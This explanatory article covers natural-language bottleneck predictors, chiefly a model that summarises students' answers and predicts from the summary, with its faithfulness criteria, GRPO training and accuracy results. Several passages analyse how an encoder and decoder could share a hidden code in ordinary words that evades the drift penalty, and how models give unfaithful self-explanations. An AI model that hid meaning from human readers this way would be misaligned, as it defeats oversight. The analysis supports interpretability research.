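# Natural-language bottlenecks: predicting from a written summary, and whether the summary is faithful

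## What is a natural-language bottleneck, and what would make its text faithful?

A natural-language bottleneck is a design for AI predictors in which one model, the encoder, reads the data about a case and writes a short text, and another model, the decoder, predicts from that text without seeing the data. The case might be a pupil, a patient or a long document; in one recent use it is the internal state of another AI system. The design is attractive because a person can read and correct the text before the decoder uses it.

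Both halves are usually language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, a word or part of a word at a time. A language model gets its abilities from training, which repeatedly adjusts a very large set of internal numbers so that the outputs score better on some measure. Engineers can also freeze one model, leaving its numbers unchanged while they train the other.

### Explanations written on the side

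A language model works entirely in numbers between reading its input text and producing its output text. An activation is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer (one stage of its processing) and one position in the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, write that they cannot easily decode these lists. So a model may predict very well which patients will fall ill, but hold what it has picked up about each patient only in a form that no doctor can check.

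One approach is to have a model write out reasons next to its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the prediction. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote learns to produce similar text, but nothing in that training requires the text to match the predictor's reasoning. They worry that a judge might read a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, find the accompanying explanation persuasive, and assume it gives the model's actual reasons.

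Language models that explain their own answers do somewhat better than that. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, the strongest from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Separate predictor models saw a question, the tested model's answer and a slightly altered question. They then had to guess the tested model's answer to the altered question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The explanations closed 11 to 37% of the gap between accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. They also helped more than explanations that other models, some of them stronger, wrote for the same answers, which suggests that a model has some access to its own reasons. But in 5 to 15% of cases, the predictors that read the explanation all guessed wrong. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on into four men and swerving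 into four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that such failures are to be expected because the same process produces both the answer and the explanation, without access to information about how that process works. The comparison with outside models suggests that models still have some self-knowledge. But this doesn't much help someone reading an explanation, because misleading explanations look like the others.

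### From named concepts to free text

A natural-language bottleneck makes a system write first and then predict from what it wrote. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived an older version of this idea that uses a fixed list of human-named features instead of text. Its system for grading arthritis in knee x-rays first estimates ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then computes the grade from those ten values alone. The prediction is f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into the ten values and f turns those values into a grade. Another of the paper's systems identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

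The restriction had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.42 for the best bottleneck models and 0.44 for an unrestricted network. On the birds, the best bottleneck model got the species wrong about 20% of the time, against 17.5% for an unrestricted network. The bottleneck also lets a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur correct that one value and see how the grade changes. Correcting two of the ten values reduced the x-ray error to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues also tried reading the same concepts out of an ordinary network after training. The readings were less accurate, and they gave no clear way to change one concept inside the network and test whether the grade depended on it.

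The design is limited by its list of concepts, which somebody has to choose in advance and use to label the training examples. Engineers Ireland, in an account of a newer method from MIT, notes that experts' concepts can be irrelevant to the task or too coarse for it, and that a network sometimes uses other information anyway, a problem known as leakage. Koh and colleagues considered making up for missing concepts by giving the final predictor direct access to the image. But they noted that the predictor might then use evidence of bone spurs from the image itself, so editing the "bone spur" value would no longer fully control how bone spurs affect the prediction.

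A bottleneck made of free text doesn't need a fixed list of concepts. Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, predict students' answers from written summaries, and argue that a sentence can express a misconception that a set of skill scores can't represent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description. Free text is harder to check, however, because there is usually no reference answer to compare it with, whereas Koh and colleagues could compare every predicted concept with a label.

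### What can get through the text

Our running example is an invented pupil, Nora. She has answered forty arithmetic questions, and an encoder has written this report on her: "Nora adds and multiplies reliably. In subtraction she always takes the smaller digit from the larger, so she goes wrong whenever she ought to borrow." She correctly writes 26 for 58 − 32, but she also writes 26 for 52 − 38, where the answer is 14.

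Write X for her forty answers, S for the report, Y for whether she gets some new question right, and Ŷ for the decoder's prediction of Y. The system is a chain:

X → S → Ŷ

Information theory puts a limit on such chains. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Its definition is

I(Y;X) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

summed over all pairs of values, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. The data-processing inequality then states that

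I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;X).

In words, no report that an encoder writes from Nora's answers can hold more information about her future answers than the answers themselves held. The proof in Sudan and Kim (2006), in *6.441 Transmission of Information*, a set of MIT lecture notes, takes two lines. The information that X and S jointly hold about Y splits up in two ways:

I(Y;X) + I(Y;S|X) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;X|S).

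The bar means "once we already know". The encoder wrote S from X, so S adds no information about Y once we know X, and I(Y;S|X) is zero. The last term is the information about Y that the summary lost. It cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

Suppose half the pupils in a school can borrow in subtraction and half cannot, and their past answers show which. For a question that needs borrowing, those answers provide one bit of information about the result. A report preserves that bit if it includes whether the pupil can borrow, but loses it if it reads "tries hard" for every pupil.

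The same inequality applies to the next step. For any given question, Ŷ cannot contain more information about Nora's forty answers than S does. The design therefore guarantees that anything the decoder learns about Nora in particular comes from the summary.

The guarantee has a gap because the decoder also has the new question and everything it learned in training about arithmetic and schoolchildren. Given a blank sheet instead of the report, it will still correctly predict that Nora can do 3 + 4. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the report contributed to it.

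A summary can still help a decoder that could have had the raw data, and the inequality doesn't rule this out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. By that measure, an encrypted message holds as much information as its decryption, though an ordinary reader can use only the decryption. They instead define information relative to a limited family of predictors, so processing can increase it. Berthon and van der Schaar found an example of this. The model Gemma 3 12B predicted simulated students' answers with 63% accuracy from the raw record and 79% from a summary it had written itself, although stronger models in the same test gained nothing.

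### Five things that "faithful" can mean

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness is the usual one, but it is too loose to test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined tests for explanations that pick out the important parts of an input. One test keeps only the selected words and measures how well the model's score for its prediction is preserved. Another deletes those words and measures how far the score falls. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", selecting "superb" may pass the first test and fail the second, since "excellent" is still there. Shanklin and colleagues proved that these tests, and a third based on small changes to the input, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithfulness" names a common requirement but leaves several choices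 open. Written summaries leave even more open, because a sentence about Nora can be false, whereas a selected word is at least in the input.

Sufficiency means that the text contains enough to make the prediction. The report on Nora has it: a decoder can work out that she will get 58 − 32 right and 52 − 38 wrong. In the notation above, perfect sufficiency is I(Y;X|S) = 0. In practice one measures it with a particular decoder and subtracts what that decoder manages without the text. Mayne and colleagues use a formula for explanations that carries over directly:

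(accuracy with text − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a decoder is right 70% of the time without a report and 85% of the time with one, the report provides half of the possible improvement.

A text is true if its claims are correct about what it describes. If we replace the second sentence of the report with "Nora panics when she ought to borrow, and guesses," the decoder will mark the same questions wrong, so the new report is as sufficient as the old one. But it is false, because Nora is following a rule, not guessing. A teacher who believed the new report would try to calm her down instead of teaching her to borrow. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a parallel point about activations in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, where they argue that a sentence can identify an internal state and still misdescribe what the state does. It is also common for a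 text to be true but not sufficient. For example, "Nora answered forty questions" is true but doesn't help the decoder predict which ones she got wrong.

Claim dependence means that changing a single claim changes the prediction. Suppose somebody edits the true claim "multiplies reliably" to "multiplies badly" and no prediction changes. The decoder was not using that claim. A teacher who corrects a claim the decoder does not use will not affect the output, and may not notice that the correction had no effect.

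Shared meaning requires the decoder to take the words as a human reader would. Suppose an encoder writes "Nora is cheerful" about pupils who cannot borrow and "Nora is quiet" about pupils who can, and a decoder trained alongside it learns this code. If Nora happens to be cheerful, the report is true. It is also sufficient for predicting her answers to questions that need borrowing, and changing the adjective flips the prediction. But her teacher would learn nothing about her subtraction from reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this kind of thing a Trojan explanation. They studied systems in which one component highlights words in a document and another predicts from the highlighted words only. A new classifier given only the positions of the highlights in film reviews recovered one system's verdict 69% of the time,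 against 50% by chance. They note that this shows the predictor could have used the positions, not that it did.

Named concepts can drift from their stated meanings in the same way. When Koh and colleagues trained both halves of the x-ray system together and gave the concept labels very little weight, replacing the model's concept values with the radiologists' true ones made its grades slightly less accurate. A frozen decoder at least cannot adapt to an encoder's nonstandard usage.

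Process faithfulness is the most demanding of the five, and probably the one most people have in mind. The text must correctly report what the encoder or decoder computed, and why. Suppose Nora's report also said, "I conclude this from her working on questions 12, 19 and 31," but the encoder produced the diagnosis because her worksheet came from a class that had not yet reached borrowing. Everything in the report about Nora would still be true, and the decoder would do just as well with it, but the account of where the diagnosis came from would be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how a highlighting system could have the same problem. In their invented example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and its short length disappointing. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", which went with bad reviews in training, but highlights "disappointed".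 The predictor then sees only "disappointed" and outputs "negative". By the usual standard that explanation is faithful, since the highlighted word was provably the predictor's only input.

The architecture guarantees none of these five properties. It guarantees only that the text is the single channel, so the prediction used nothing about Nora that was not in the text in some form. The computations that write and read the text are as unreadable as before. Sufficiency comes closest to being automatic, because training rewards it and held-out questions measure it, though only for the decoder and the kind of question in use. Checking truth requires a record of the case from a source other than the text. Checking claim dependence requires editing claims one at a time, and checking shared meaning requires giving the text to a reader who did not train with the encoder. Process faithfulness has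 to be tested with experiments on the models themselves.

Asking teachers whether the report rings true cannot replace these tests. Jacovi and Goldberg warned in the earlier of their two papers that such ratings measure plausibility, and that a claim to be "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any other. They also advised measuring how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, instead of expecting a yes or a no, since any readable account of a large model leaves things out. Berthon and van der Schaar write that their design "ensures faithful summaries" because training penalises a summary that fails to predict. That is a good argument for sufficiency, but if the score counts only right and wrong answers, a summary with the false sentence about Nora's panic scores as well as one with the true sentence.

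## How does a language bottleneck model turn a student's answers into a prediction?

The language bottleneck model predicts a student's new answers from a written summary of the old ones. Berthon and van der Schaar published it in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Its design borrows from two families of models that education researchers already had for closely related tasks.

Knowledge tracing predicts whether a student will get the next question right from the questions and answers so far. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Abboud, Woodhead and others) describes the usual models as small and specialised, and notes that learning platforms can use the predictions to intervene effectively. Many newer knowledge tracing models are neural networks that represent the student as a long list of numbers, which is no easier to read than an activation. Cognitive diagnosis instead describes the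 student at one point in time. Its models usually start from a table of the skills each question requires and estimate how far the student has mastered each skill. One classic model, DINA, treats every skill as either mastered or not, assumes that a student needs all the skills listed for a question to answer it correctly, and allows for slips and lucky guesses.

Such a report can be accurate on average and still leave out what a teacher needs. For one simulated student, the neural diagnosis model NeuralCDM estimated proficiency at 0.59 in addition, 0.53 in subtraction, 0.76 in multiplication and 0.23 in division. The student had been given full mastery of everything except division, but also forgot to carry, failed with negative numbers and failed any question with a 6 in it. A teacher could not tell from the 0.53 for subtraction that negative numbers were part of the trouble.

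### Reasoning back from answers to knowledge

Berthon and van der Schaar treat the task as an inverse problem, which means reasoning from effects back to their cause. Nora's knowledge, K, produced her forty answers so far and will produce her next ones. The system has to infer K from the forty answers, and its estimate is the summary S. Cognitive diagnosis takes the same approach but limits the estimate to scores for a list of skills. A free-text estimate can also include a rule, such as "fails whenever she has to borrow".

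Inverse problems often have more than one solution, and here the data make that worse. The paper's notation includes the student's actual response, but its prompts include only the question and whether the student got it right. So the encoder would see that Nora got 52 − 38 wrong, but not that she wrote 26. From forty such entries it could work out that she fails whenever she has to borrow, but not that she takes the smaller digit from the larger, because a pupil who left all those questions blank would have the same record. At best it could guess her method from what its training text contained about common subtraction mistakes.

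Berthon and van der Schaar compare finding a good summary to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. In this analogy, the summary is the program and the decoder is the computer that runs it. A short summary that reproduces all of Nora's results has probably captured the pattern behind them, because it is too short to list them one by one. The analogy gives a decent reason to keep summaries short but a weaker reason to believe them, because "fails when borrowing" is shorter than the rule Nora actually follows.

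The method also assumes that a student's knowledge stays constant over the period the summary covers. If Nora's teacher explained borrowing to her after question 20, her early mistakes would no longer reflect what she knows, and no single statement about her subtraction would fit the whole record. Cognitive diagnosis makes the same assumption, but knowledge tracing mostly doesn't, because it follows students over weeks or months in which they are supposed to be learning.

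To make the assumption plausible for real pupils, the researchers kept only single sittings. From the records of Eedi, an online maths platform, they took runs of at least 40 questions with no more than three minutes between answers. They dropped answers given in under five seconds, which were probably guesses, and were left with 623 runs. For XES3G5M, a dataset from a large maths platform with questions in Chinese, they allowed gaps of ten minutes and runs of 34 questions, because a stricter filter might not have left enough data to train the rival models. They acknowledge that tiredness or loss of motivation can change a student's performance even within one sitting. They suggest extending the model with a state that stays fixed within a session and changes between sessions, but they have not built this.

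### The two models at work

In symbols, the encoder f turns the record X into a summary, and the decoder g turns the summary and a new question q into a probability that the student's answer will be correct:

S = f(X)

g(q, S) = p(correct | q, S)

Both f and g are ordinary language models given short instructions. The encoder's prompt contains an instruction to write a concise summary, within a word limit, of the information needed to predict the student's answer to any new question. The student's record follows, with one question per line, each marked correct or incorrect. The decoder's prompt contains the summary, one new question, and an instruction to predict "Yes" or "No". When the decoder's scores for those two words are accessible, the researchers choose the word with the higher score.

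The encoder writes a single summary of Nora without seeing the new questions, and every prediction about her has to come from that summary. A model that instead explains each prediction separately can give one reason for expecting her to fail 52 − 38 and an incompatible reason for expecting her to get 61 − 27 right.

Because the encoder is a general language model, it can also summarize a student who was not in its training data. The cognitive diagnosis models in the comparison learn a separate set of numbers for each student, so they need refitting for each new one. However, the language bottleneck model needs the wording of the questions, and many older datasets record only question ID numbers.

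The bottleneck's narrowness depends on the experiment. For simulated students, the encoder usually had to fit 50 answers into 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is two to three tokens per answer, so the encoder had to generalise. For the real pupils, it had 512 tokens for 30 answers, or about 17 tokens each, which is nearly enough to name the topic of every question and whether the pupil got it right. A summary of that length may still describe the pupil's understanding, but the token limit alone doesn't ensure that it does.

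### What training rewards

An untrained encoder tends to write the sort of thing one finds in a school report: good at this, weaker at that. Berthon and van der Schaar found that standard summaries often captured the broad level of skill but missed the systematic mistakes. They therefore train the encoder by rewarding it for summaries that help the decoder. Their general formula for the reward is

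R(S; g) = φ( accuracy on past answers, accuracy on new answers, |S|, Ω(S) ),

where |S| is the length of the summary, Ω(S) covers any requirement on its form, such as a section on misconceptions, and φ is whatever rule combines the four into one number.

An encoder with enough space could achieve high accuracy on past answers by copying them into the summary, but high accuracy on new answers requires finding something about the student that also applies to questions outside the record. The length term discourages padding, and Ω lets a school, for example, require a particular kind of content.

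The reward in the main training run was much simpler than the formula. It was only the decoder's accuracy on 20 unseen questions, and a 128-token limit kept the summaries short. The reward did not include a check of the summary's sentences against the student's real state. The researchers had that state for every simulated student, but used it only afterwards to evaluate the summaries.

In a separate run, the researchers rewarded summaries that contained the word "misconception". After a few training steps, the share of summaries containing it rose from under 80% to over 95%. This shows that a reward can shape what the encoder writes about. However, this reward depends only on the word being present, so a summary that invents a misconception earns the same bonus as one that finds a real one.

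### One step of training

A count of correct predictions doesn't indicate which words in a summary to change, so reinforcement learning trains the encoder by trial and error. For each student, the encoder writes a group of candidate summaries, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. The version used here, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each candidate against the rest of its group. The main run used groups of five, but four make the arithmetic easier.

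Suppose the encoder writes four summaries of Nora, and a frozen decoder uses each in turn to predict the same 20 new answers. It gets 14, 16, 16 and 18 of them right, so the rewards are 0.70, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90. Each candidate's advantage is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average is 0.80. The squared distances from it are 0.01, 0, 0 and 0.01, which average 0.005, and the square root of that is about 0.071. So the advantages are −0.10/0.071, 0, 0 and 0.10/0.071, or about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

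Training then adjusts the encoder to make the summary that led to 18 correct predictions more probable and the one that led to 14 less probable. The two in the middle have no effect of this kind. In full, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ [ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ − β D(π ‖ π₀) ],

where i runs over the candidate summaries, t over the tokens in each, and N is the total number of tokens in the group. Aᵢ is the advantage. The factor ρᵢₜ is the encoder's probability for a token divided by a fixed copy of the same probability. It always equals 1, but because the copy stays fixed while the top half can move, it lets the training procedure work out how a change to the encoder would raise or lower that token's probability. The last term is the penalty for drift, which we come to below.

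Some students are erratic and hard to predict from any summary. Comparing each summary only with others about the same student lets the encoder learn which description of a difficult student is best without being penalized for the difficulty. For example, if the decoder had got 4, 6, 6 and 8 right, the advantages would have been the same as before. If all four summaries score the same, their advantages are zero and the encoder learns nothing from that student in that step.

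The formula gives every token in a summary the same advantage, and the update doesn't directly depend on whether a sentence is true. If the best summary of Nora contains two true sentences that helped the decoder and a false one that made no difference, the update makes all three more likely. Over many students, the effect on useless false sentences may cancel out, since they will appear in bad summaries as often as in good ones.

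In another experiment, Berthon and van der Schaar trained two identical systems and gave each two of the student's misconceptions as extra help during training. One system received them in the encoder's input, the other in the decoder's. Both were then tested without help. After one pass through 800 students, accuracy had risen from about 80% to 84% in the system helped at the encoder, but only from 79% to 80% in the other. Berthon and van der Schaar suggest that the encoder used the extra information to make sense of patterns in the answers. The arithmetic of GRPO may be another reason. When the decoder is told that a student fails with negative numbers, it can predict the answers to those questions whatever the summary contains. The candidate summaries then get more similar scores on the very questions where a better summary would have stood out.

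### The penalty for drift

An encoder trained only to maximize reward might start to write in odd language, as long as the decoder still predicted well. The term β D(π ‖ π₀) discourages this by penalizing the encoder for moving away from the original model. Here π is the current encoder and π₀ is the original model before training. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The weight β was 0.04.

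To get a feel for the size of the penalty, suppose the original model would choose between "weak" and "inconsistent" with equal probability, and the trained one picks "inconsistent" 90% of the time. The divergence at that word is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37,

and multiplying by 0.04 gives a penalty of about 0.015. Next to an advantage of 1.41 that is small. A change of wording that reliably improves the predictions can therefore outweigh it, and the penalty mostly restrains changes that bring no reward.

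*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* describes a related system, in which a model has to answer from its own written reasoning alone, and argues that this kind of penalty discourages hidden codes in practice. That seems plausible, because strange text is improbable under the original model and is therefore penalized heavily. But "inconsistent" and "weak" are both ordinary English words, so an encoder could learn to use one of them as a code with very little penalty.

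### The student who fails with nines

The main training run used simulated students, whose answers follow fixed rules. A student gets a mastered operation right unless a misconception applies, and always gets an unmastered one wrong. The encoder was Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and the decoder was the larger Gemma 3 27B, which was kept frozen. The researchers trained the encoder on 800 students and tested it on 200 others. They used LoRA, a common training method that adds a small set of numbers to the model and adjusts only those.

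The paper tracks the encoder's summary of one student through this training. The student has mastered everything except subtraction, but fails every multiplication that involves a 9. At the start, the summary contains inaccuracies and misses the problem with nines. By the end, it captures the student's whole state, including that problem.

The encoder would typically have only two or three wrong multiplication answers from which to spot the rule, in a record where all the subtractions are wrong as well. The simulation spreads its questions evenly over four operations, so about 12 of the 50 questions in the record would be multiplications. If each number from 1 to 10 is equally likely, 19% of multiplications contain at least one 9.

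The reward for spotting the rule about nines is equally small. Among the 20 new questions, about five would be multiplications, and about one of those would contain a 9. A summary that got the four operations right but didn't mention nines would already lead to about 19 correct predictions, so including the rule would add roughly one more.

GRPO can still pick up a difference that small. If three candidates earn 0.95 and a fourth, the only one to mention the nines, earns 1.00, the advantages are about −0.58 for each of the three and 1.73 for the fourth. The fourth's advantage is larger than the 1.41 that Nora's best summary received for being two questions above the average, because the formula divides by a much smaller spread. This sensitivity also makes training noisy, since a summary that gets one extra prediction right by luck receives the same 1.73. For some students, none of the 20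 questions will test the misconception, so finding it doesn't increase the reward.

So the training signal is strong and steady for getting the four operations right, but weak and patchy for finding particular misconceptions. The results across all the test students fit this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the summaries with the students' true states. The summaries became better at describing mastery of the operations as training went on, but their rate of detecting misconceptions did not change significantly. The student with the nines shows what the method can do in a good case, which is probably not what it usually does.

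This training also takes a lot of computation. Each time a student comes up, the model generates five candidate summaries, and the decoder makes 20 predictions from each, one per question. That is 100 predictions per student, so one pass through 800 students takes 80,000.

### Training one half at a time

In the first version of the work, the decoder stays frozen. To justify focusing on the encoder, Berthon and van der Schaar tested how hard each half's job is. They gave decoders a perfect summary, the actual rules of each simulated student, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, predicted 98% of answers correctly without further training. They also paired strong models with weak ones. Accuracy was 77% when GPT-4o wrote the summaries and the small model Qwen2.5-7B predicted from them, and 67% when the roles were reversed. Writing a good summary appears to be the harder part, at least for these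 students. Real pupils make slips that can't be predicted from any summary, so the 98% shouldn't be expected to carry over to them.

A frozen decoder also can't learn a code such as "cheerful" for pupils who can't borrow, so an encoder that began to use one would get low rewards. But the encoder can still adapt to the decoder. If the decoder reacted too weakly to "sometimes struggles" and about right to "always fails", training would favour "always fails" even for pupils who sometimes succeed.

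The revised version adds a method for training the decoder. GPT-5 writes summaries for a set of training students, and the researchers pair each summary with new questions and the student's real results on them. Gemma 3 12B then learns, through supervised training, to output the correct "Yes" or "No" given the summary and the question. GPT-5 doesn't change. The trained decoder outperformed GPT-5 as a decoder when both read the same GPT-5 summaries.

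That gain need not come from reading the summaries better. During this training, the decoder also receives the questions and thousands of real results, so it can learn which topics pupils generally find harder. It can also learn what GPT-5's phrases tend to mean in practice, such as how often a pupil described as "generally solid" gets things wrong. A teacher might expect fewer mistakes from such a pupil than the decoder does. This problem is milder than a private code, which the two models cannot develop together because GPT-5 receives no feedback from the decoder. But the trained decoder no longer interprets the summaries as an outsider would.

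The experiments divide up as follows.

| Experiment | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run, simulated students | Gemma 3 12B, trained | Gemma 3 27B, frozen |
| Reward for the word "misconception" | Gemma 3 12B, trained | Gemma 3 27B, frozen |
| Extra information during training | Gemma 3 12B, trained | Gemma 3 27B, frozen |
| Decoder training | GPT-5, unchanged | Gemma 3 12B, trained |
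| Comparisons of untrained models | Usually the same model in both roles | Unchanged |

None of the runs trains the encoder and decoder together. The example student comes from the main run, so none of the improvement in that student's summary comes from training the decoder to interpret it.

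## How accurate are predictions made from a summary, and what does the summary reveal?

Berthon and van der Schaar measured accuracy on simulated students and on the real pupils from Eedi and XES3G5M. The simulated students answer one-step arithmetic questions, with numbers from 0 to 15 in addition and subtraction and from 1 to 10 in multiplication and division. Their misconceptions are of six kinds, such as always rounding down in division or failing whenever a number is above 10.

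| | Simulated | Eedi | XES3G5M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,000 | 623 | 996 |
| Different questions | 5,000 | 3,401 | 3,221 |
| Skills or topics | 4 | 1,284 | 803 |
| Share of answers that are correct | 55% | 68% | 85% |
| Past answers in the encoder's input | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Students in the test | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| New questions per student | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The real records contain much less evidence about each skill. On average, an Eedi pupil answered fewer than two questions on each topic that came up. If a summary of such a pupil mentions trouble with adding fractions, the evidence may be a single wrong answer.

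### What the bottleneck costs

To find out how much a summary loses, the researchers also tested each model by direct prompting, where the model sees the student's whole record and predicts each new answer from it. In the runs with a bottleneck, the same model wrote the summary and predicted from it. All the models had to respond without first reasoning step by step in writing.

| Model | Simulated, direct | Simulated, summary | Eedi, direct | Eedi, summary |
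|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Always guessing "correct" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Berthon and van der Schaar conclude that accuracy through a summary typically stays within two percentage points of direct prediction, and is often higher. That holds for nine of the fourteen comparisons. But OpenAI's three models, which were the best at predicting simulated answers directly, lost at least three points in four of their six comparisons. The large gains all come from the two Gemma models on simulated students, where their direct scores were poor.

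Most of the errors on simulated students come from the difficulty of working out a student's rules, rather than from the bottleneck. GPT-4o predicted 98% of answers correctly from the true rules, 85% from the raw record and 80% from its own summary. So roughly 13 of the 18 lost points come from having to infer the rules from 50 answers, and about five from fitting the result into 128 tokens.

Training the encoder recovers some of the lost accuracy. Before training, predictions from Gemma 3 12B's summaries were 92% accurate for students with no misconceptions and 74% accurate for those with three or more. After training, the figures were 99% and 82%. Overall accuracy, weighted by group size, rose from about 78% to 85%, which is better than GPT-4o's 81% on the same students.

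### Always guessing "correct"

On Eedi, predictions from GPT-5's summaries were 68% accurate. Predicting that every pupil gets every question right would also score about 68%, since that is the share of correct answers in the whole filtered dataset. The test used only 400 answers from 100 pupils, so its share of correct answers could easily be two or three points higher or lower. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5's three-point drop in accuracy from direct prompting to the summary.

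The sufficiency formula given earlier can be applied here by using the constant guess in place of a decoder that has no text. On simulated students, GPT-5's summaries provide (0.87 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 71% of the possible improvement. On Eedi they provide (0.68 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0%, and even the full record provides about 9%. On XES3G5M, where pupils get 85% of answers right, the constant guess is more accurate than every system that predicted from a summary.

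A crude summary might do slightly better than the constant guess. Suppose it gave only the share of the 30 past questions that the pupil got right, and the decoder predicted "Yes" for every pupil above half. Eedi pupils' success rates have a standard deviation of 18 points, so some pupils fall below half. If the rates roughly follow a bell curve, this rule would score about 69 or 70%. GPT-5's 512-token summaries would have to beat that figure for their accuracy to be evidence that they describe anything more specific than the pupil's general ability.

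Other tests of untrained language models on real pupils have had similar results. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) used a different selection of Eedi data, in which always guessing "correct" scores 66.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, also scored 66.5%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 58.6%. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) tested four larger open models on American pupils' maths answers, where always guessing "correct" scores 51.3%. The best model beat this by about five points. Another, Llama 3.3 70B, identified 85% of the right answers but only 13% of the wrong ones, so a tutoring program that relied on it would miss most of the pupils who were struggling. None of these models had to predict from a written summary, so a summary can't explain their low scores.

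### Ranking answers instead of counting them

Accuracy can hide what a predictor has picked up, because it depends on where the predictor draws the line between "Yes" and "No". A common alternative is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one answer that a student got right and one that a student got wrong, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the predictor gave the right one the higher score:

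AUC = p(score of a right answer > score of a wrong answer),

with ties counting as half. A constant guess has an AUC of 0.5, however many answers are correct, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

Suppose a decoder predicts Nora's chance of answering each of four questions correctly. It gives 90% and 80% for the two she gets right, and 70% and 60% for the two she gets wrong. With a cut-off of 50%, it predicts "Yes" every time and is right half the time. But its AUC is 1, because it ranked both questions she got right above both she got wrong. Moving the cut-off to 75% would make every prediction correct.

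Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on simulated students was 0.63 when it predicted directly from the raw record and 0.79 when it predicted from the summary. The summary probably didn't make the information easier to use, but happened to correct a badly placed cut-off. AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.85, which means the chance of ranking a pair of answers the wrong way round rose from 4% to 15%. On Eedi, too, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.62 while AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.64, so the summaries lost a fair amount of information in both cases. The specialised model NeuralCDM had the same AUC of 0.96 on simulated students and got 90% of answers right, so Gemma might have come close to 90% from the raw record with a better cut-off.

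The first version of the paper supports this reading. In that version, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.79 on simulated students by direct prompting, the same as through its summary. In the revision, the direct score fell to 0.63 and the summary score didn't change. The ban on step-by-step reasoning can't explain the drop, because both versions list the same settings for this comparison, including the ban. The ban could put direct prompting at a disadvantage, since the model has to answer "Yes" or "No" at once while an encoder can use its 128 tokens to work things out, but that fits badly with the AUC of 0.96 that Gemma reached without writing anything down. A small change in the prompt that pushed all the answers towards one word would explain both the lower score and the high AUC, although Berthon and van der Schaar give no reason for the drop.

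Having room to reason could still help other models. The researchers report no AUC for the GPT models as decoders, because they collected only the words "Yes" and "No", not the scores behind them. So GPT-5's identical 0.87 on simulated students might include a loss like Gemma's, or some benefit from having written a summary first. A fairer comparison would let the direct model write 128 tokens of notes before each answer. The benefit of reasoning may be small for real pupils. Worden and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-Next, and the one that reasons at length before answering was barely better at predicting pupils' results.

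Measured by AUC, predictions made from summaries beat a constant guess on Eedi. Gemma's AUC is 0.64, compared with 0.5 for a constant guess and 0.51 to 0.56 for the four models that Worden and colleagues tested with full histories. But a decoder can also score above 0.5 from the questions alone, so measuring the summary's contribution would require running the same decoder on the same questions with a blank summary or another pupil's.

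### Longer summaries and stronger encoders

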